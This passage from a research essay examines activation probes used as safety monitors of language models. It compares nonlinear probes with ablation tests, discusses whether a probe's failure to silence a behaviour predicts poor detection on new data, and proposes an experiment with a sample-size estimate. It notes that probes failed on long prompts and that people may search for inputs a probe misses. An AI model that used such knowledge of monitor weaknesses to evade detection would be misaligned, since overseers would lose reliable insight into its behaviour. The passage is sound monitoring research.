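Requiring a probe to silence the behaviour would also be hard to apply to many current monitors, because nonlinear probes have no single direction to ablate. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms that a monitor computes only when the simpler score is inconclusive. With one added term, the score is

s = b + w·x + λ(u·x)²

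and its gradient is

∇s = w + 2λ(u·x)u

The score rises fastest along its gradient, which now depends on the activation x. Ablating both w and u would remove more of the activation than the score of any one prompt depends on. On some models the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt.

Reflection AI's probe compresses each activation into 64 features before its recurrent network processes them. Ablating every direction that contributes to those features would be closer to the large erasures in amnesic probing, which can damage much else in the model. A developer who required a single direction whose ablation silences the behaviour would have to give up such probes, including the one that did much better than the linear probes in the Gemini tests.

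### Whether failure to silence predicts failure to detect

If probes whose directions can be ablated without silencing the behaviour also fail more often on new data, developers could use ablation as an early warning even without knowing why. None of the studies discussed here tests this. A test would have to measure both the effect of ablation and accuracy on new data for the same set of probes.

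The nearest evidence, from experiments by Emneby and colleagues, is mixed. A weak causal effect was associated with worse predictions on held-out examples in Llama-2-7B, but with better predictions in their small transformer. Both tests used held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, so neither shows what happens when topic or style changes.

Direct tests on new data have already proved useful. The Gemini team discovered that its probes failed on long prompts by testing them on such prompts, and largely fixed the problem by changing how the probe combines tokens. An ablation experiment would not have revealed this problem, because it came from averaging the scores and not from the direction alone. People may also deliberately search for inputs that a probe misses, and a probe that passes an ablation test may still miss them.

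Researchers could test whether a probe's silencing effect predicts its accuracy on new data by training probes for one behaviour with different methods, penalties and layers. They would ablate each probe's direction with a refit check and measure the probe's AUROC on several unfamiliar datasets. The probes would need to be equally accurate on the original data, since a weak probe is likely to do badly on both tests. Researchers would need about 29 independent probes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between silencing and accuracy on new data. Probes trained on the same model and prompts are not independent, so the real number would be higher.
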